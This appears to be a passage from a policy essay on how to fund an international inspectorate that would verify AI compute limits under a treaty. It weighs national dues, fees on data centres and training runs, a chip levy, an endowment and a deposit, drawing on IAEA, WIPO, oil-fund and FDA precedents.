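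Whether a country appears to pay too much or too little can also depend on the measure used. Findlay compared what countries pay the IAEA with two measures of how much they gain from nuclear power. Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom paid too little judged by the share of their own electricity that came from reactors, but too much judged by their share of the world's nuclear electricity. With AI, governments could argue over whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards the American or the Malaysian share. Billing the host country would charge the country where the inspectors work, while billing the owner's country would stop companies from lowering their home country's dues by building abroad.

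Compute dues would give governments only a weak reason to declare fewer chips. If the world has 20 million high-end chips, the figure used in the earlier cost estimate, $500 million a year comes to $25 per chip, or about 0.05% of a chip's price. A government that hid chips would almost certainly be doing it for other reasons.

### Each power pays its own inspectors

The United States and China could instead each pay for their own inspections, as Washington and Moscow did under START. They would not need a shared budget or a body to collect contributions. A government that stopped paying would weaken only its own inspections, unless the treaty required both sides' inspectors to approve training runs.

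Scher and colleagues combine this arrangement with a common budget. The United States and China would verify in parallel, and a central technical body would do only the work that must be done centrally, such as maintaining the limits on training. The common budget could then be much smaller than $500 million. But the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the two countries, so other countries would depend heavily on these two rivals to tell them whether the treaty was working.

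### International bodies that charge users

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly from companies and inventors seeking patents in several countries at once. Applicants usually pay through a national patent office, which passes the money on. If they do not pay, their applications lapse. The United States owes WIPO only a little over a million Swiss francs a year in dues, so a late US payment hardly matters. Governments set the fees, which limits the applicants' influence.

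People want WIPO's services, so it can enforce payment by refusing to serve those who do not pay. An AI inspectorate could hardly respond to an unpaid bill by withholding inspections, since few AI companies would want them.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are a closer match, because oil companies have to pay. The Funds compensate people harmed by spills from tankers. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes a year of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state must contribute in proportion to the amount. Governments report the quantities, and the Funds bill the receivers directly.

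This system depends on governments to report honestly and on time. A government does not normally owe the money if a company in its country fails to pay. The United States has its own fund and has not joined, and China has joined only for Hong Kong. An AI levy that left out the United States and China would miss about 90% of the compute.

### Proposals to charge the nuclear industry

Similar ideas for the IAEA have never made much progress. Roger Howsley, then head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, wanted the agency to move towards charging users for safeguards and other services. According to Findlay, a charge of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour on the world's nuclear electricity would have raised $360 million in 2014. Thomas Shea, a safeguards expert, suggested that the agency estimate the cost of inspecting each new plant and that construction companies include it in the plant's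 price.

Toomey, Wyse and colleagues (2012), in *Alternate Funding Sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency*, assessed such ideas for the US government at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They looked for funding that was sufficient, assured, predictable and suitable for an independent agency. They rejected fees and a tax on nuclear facilities because governments would disagree over what to charge for and the IAEA has no legal power to tax members beyond their dues.

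The legal objection is much weaker for AI, because governments could write a charge into a new treaty from the start, as they did for oil. The political objection still applies, and Findlay expects both industry and governments to resist. In 2006, French President Jacques Chirac proposed a tax on airline tickets to pay for development. France introduced the tax that year, several other countries followed, and the money helped to start Unitaid, an agency that pays for medicines in poorer countries. Findlay is therefore too gloomy when he cites the tax as an example and says it "sank without a trace". Each government collected the tax under its own law, so no international body needed the power to collect it.

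Voluntary contributions from companies have raised far less. The UN Environment Programme had a unit of 32 full-time staff working with banks and insurers, but private companies supplied only $5.5 million, or 2.5% of the programme's budget, in 2012. The International Civil Aviation Organization hoped to earn $15 million from 2014 to 2016, largely by selling data and services. The IAEA's appeals to private donors have mostly disappointed. World Nuclear News' *IAEA could benefit from non-state funding, says report* describes a working group that looked for private money for nuclear security and technical cooperation, neither of which includes safeguards inspections.

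### Fees on data centres and training runs

An inspectorate, or governments on its behalf, could charge the owners of monitored data centres. If the 1,000 largest sites in the earlier estimate shared the $500 million equally, each would pay $500,000. A charge per chip would be fairer. At about $31 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would pay $3.1 million a year and one with 6,700 chips about $209,000. The larger site's charge would be less than 0.1% of the value of its chips.

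*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also recommends a sliding scale. The idea comes from the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay for safety inspections at their suppliers' factories. Companies would pay into a common pool, and if one needed an additional assessment, someone independent would approve the assessment's scope and budget. That would make it harder for the company to pay for a narrow investigation.

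If a large company stopped paying, its government could fine it or suspend its licence to operate. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on following the rules, and governments could make payment one of those rules. But a government that wanted to weaken the inspectors could decline to act, which would give it the same power as a government that withholds its dues, with less public embarrassment.

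Fees for approving individual training runs would raise little under a strict treaty. The largest run that either draft allows without a special exemption is 10²⁴ operations, which uses about $290,000 of chip time at the prices in the earlier estimate. Charging that much for each of 1,000 such runs would raise $290 million, but it would double the cost of each run, and few developers would pay that. An inspectorate that needed the fees would also have a reason to approve more runs.

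### A levy on advanced chips

A levy would be easier to collect from chipmakers than from data centres because there are so few chipmakers. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The government where a chip is made or sold could add the levy to the chip's price and pass the money on.

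If companies replace a fifth of the world's chips each year, a levy of $125 on each new chip, only 0.27% of its price, would raise $500 million a year.

A levy on a few companies gives their governments a lot of control over the income, because any one government could order a stop to the transfers or threaten to. Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest handling this as the IAEA does, through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. That agreement could also cover the levy, but China might object to treating Taiwan as a separate payer.

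Income from a levy on chip sales would also fall just when the treaty began to work. If limits on AI halved chip sales, the levy would raise only $250 million, but inspectors would still have to watch almost all the chips companies already owned. The OPCW had a similar problem with its inspection charges when the destruction of chemical weapons ran late. A yearly charge on existing chips would bring in steadier income than a levy on new ones.

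### An endowment or a deposit

An endowment is a sum that donors give once and managers invest, so that the returns pay for work every year. Toomey and colleagues thought this the best option for the IAEA and proposed a €2 billion fund, financed by companies and philanthropists. Professional managers would run it outside the agency, and a group of investment experts and people chosen by the agency's departments would advise on how to spend the returns. A tenth of the fund would stay available for emergencies.

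Donors to an endowment could no longer threaten to stop paying once they had given the money, but getting them to give it is difficult. Toomey and colleagues thought philanthropists could support an endowment but declined to predict whether the agency could raise the money. They had rejected ordinary charity because it could not guarantee enough income, yet their endowment would have to begin with a very large charitable donation. Findlay supports an endowment for extraordinary needs but not for normal operating costs, partly because many people think governments should pay for those.

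For AI, the sums would be much larger. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year (an illustrative figure), it would need $12.5 billion to support an inspectorate that costs $500 million a year. A one-off charge of $625 on each existing chip would raise that much. The fund could still lose value in the markets, and the country holding its assets could freeze them. An inspectorate that never had to ask its members for money would also have less reason to answer to them.

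A deposit would be cheaper. Each member could pay its first year's dues twice, and the inspectorate would keep the extra $500 million for years when someone did not pay. Members could also pay further ahead. Toomey and colleagues suggested billing IAEA members one or two budget cycles early, so that the money would arrive before the work began. A government could still refuse to pay, but the inspectors would have at least a year to find other funding.

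### Should AI companies pay?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives the main argument for charging AI companies, which is that they create the risks and profit from the products, so they should pay to have them checked. It compares them with drug companies, which pay for the tests their products need while a public regulator decides whether the products are safe.

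Company funding could also grow with the inspectors' work, because a charge on each chip would raise more money as companies installed more chips. The IAEA's budget, by contrast, is capped. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single data centre could hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A charge of $25 a year on each would raise $500 million a year from a data centre with 20 million of them. Receiving that much from one data centre could make the inspectorate dependent on a single company.

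The most serious objection to charging AI companies for verification is that the verifier would depend on them for money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would forbid companies to choose their evaluator or influence the result. This removes the most direct pressure, but a company can also lobby over the size of the fee and how inspectors spend it. In the United States, drug companies' fees pay for most of the Food and Drug Administration's work on human medicines, and the agency negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with the industry every five years. These negotiations give the industry a say in how quickly the agency must work, though they don't let companies buy approvals.

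The companies may also pass the cost on to their customers by raising prices, although the payer principle assumes that developers will bear it. With a charge of $25 a year per chip, the increase would be too small to matter much. It would matter more under a treaty that covered every small data centre, where inspections could cost 25 times as much.

Company money is worth using, but governments should remain responsible for paying the inspectorate. It could bill each government in proportion to the chips on its territory, and the government could recover the money from the companies that own the chips. Inspectors would then never have to negotiate with the firms they inspect, and the inspectorate would not lose income if a company went bankrupt. The United States would still owe most of the money, so governments would have to deposit at least a year's dues to join.
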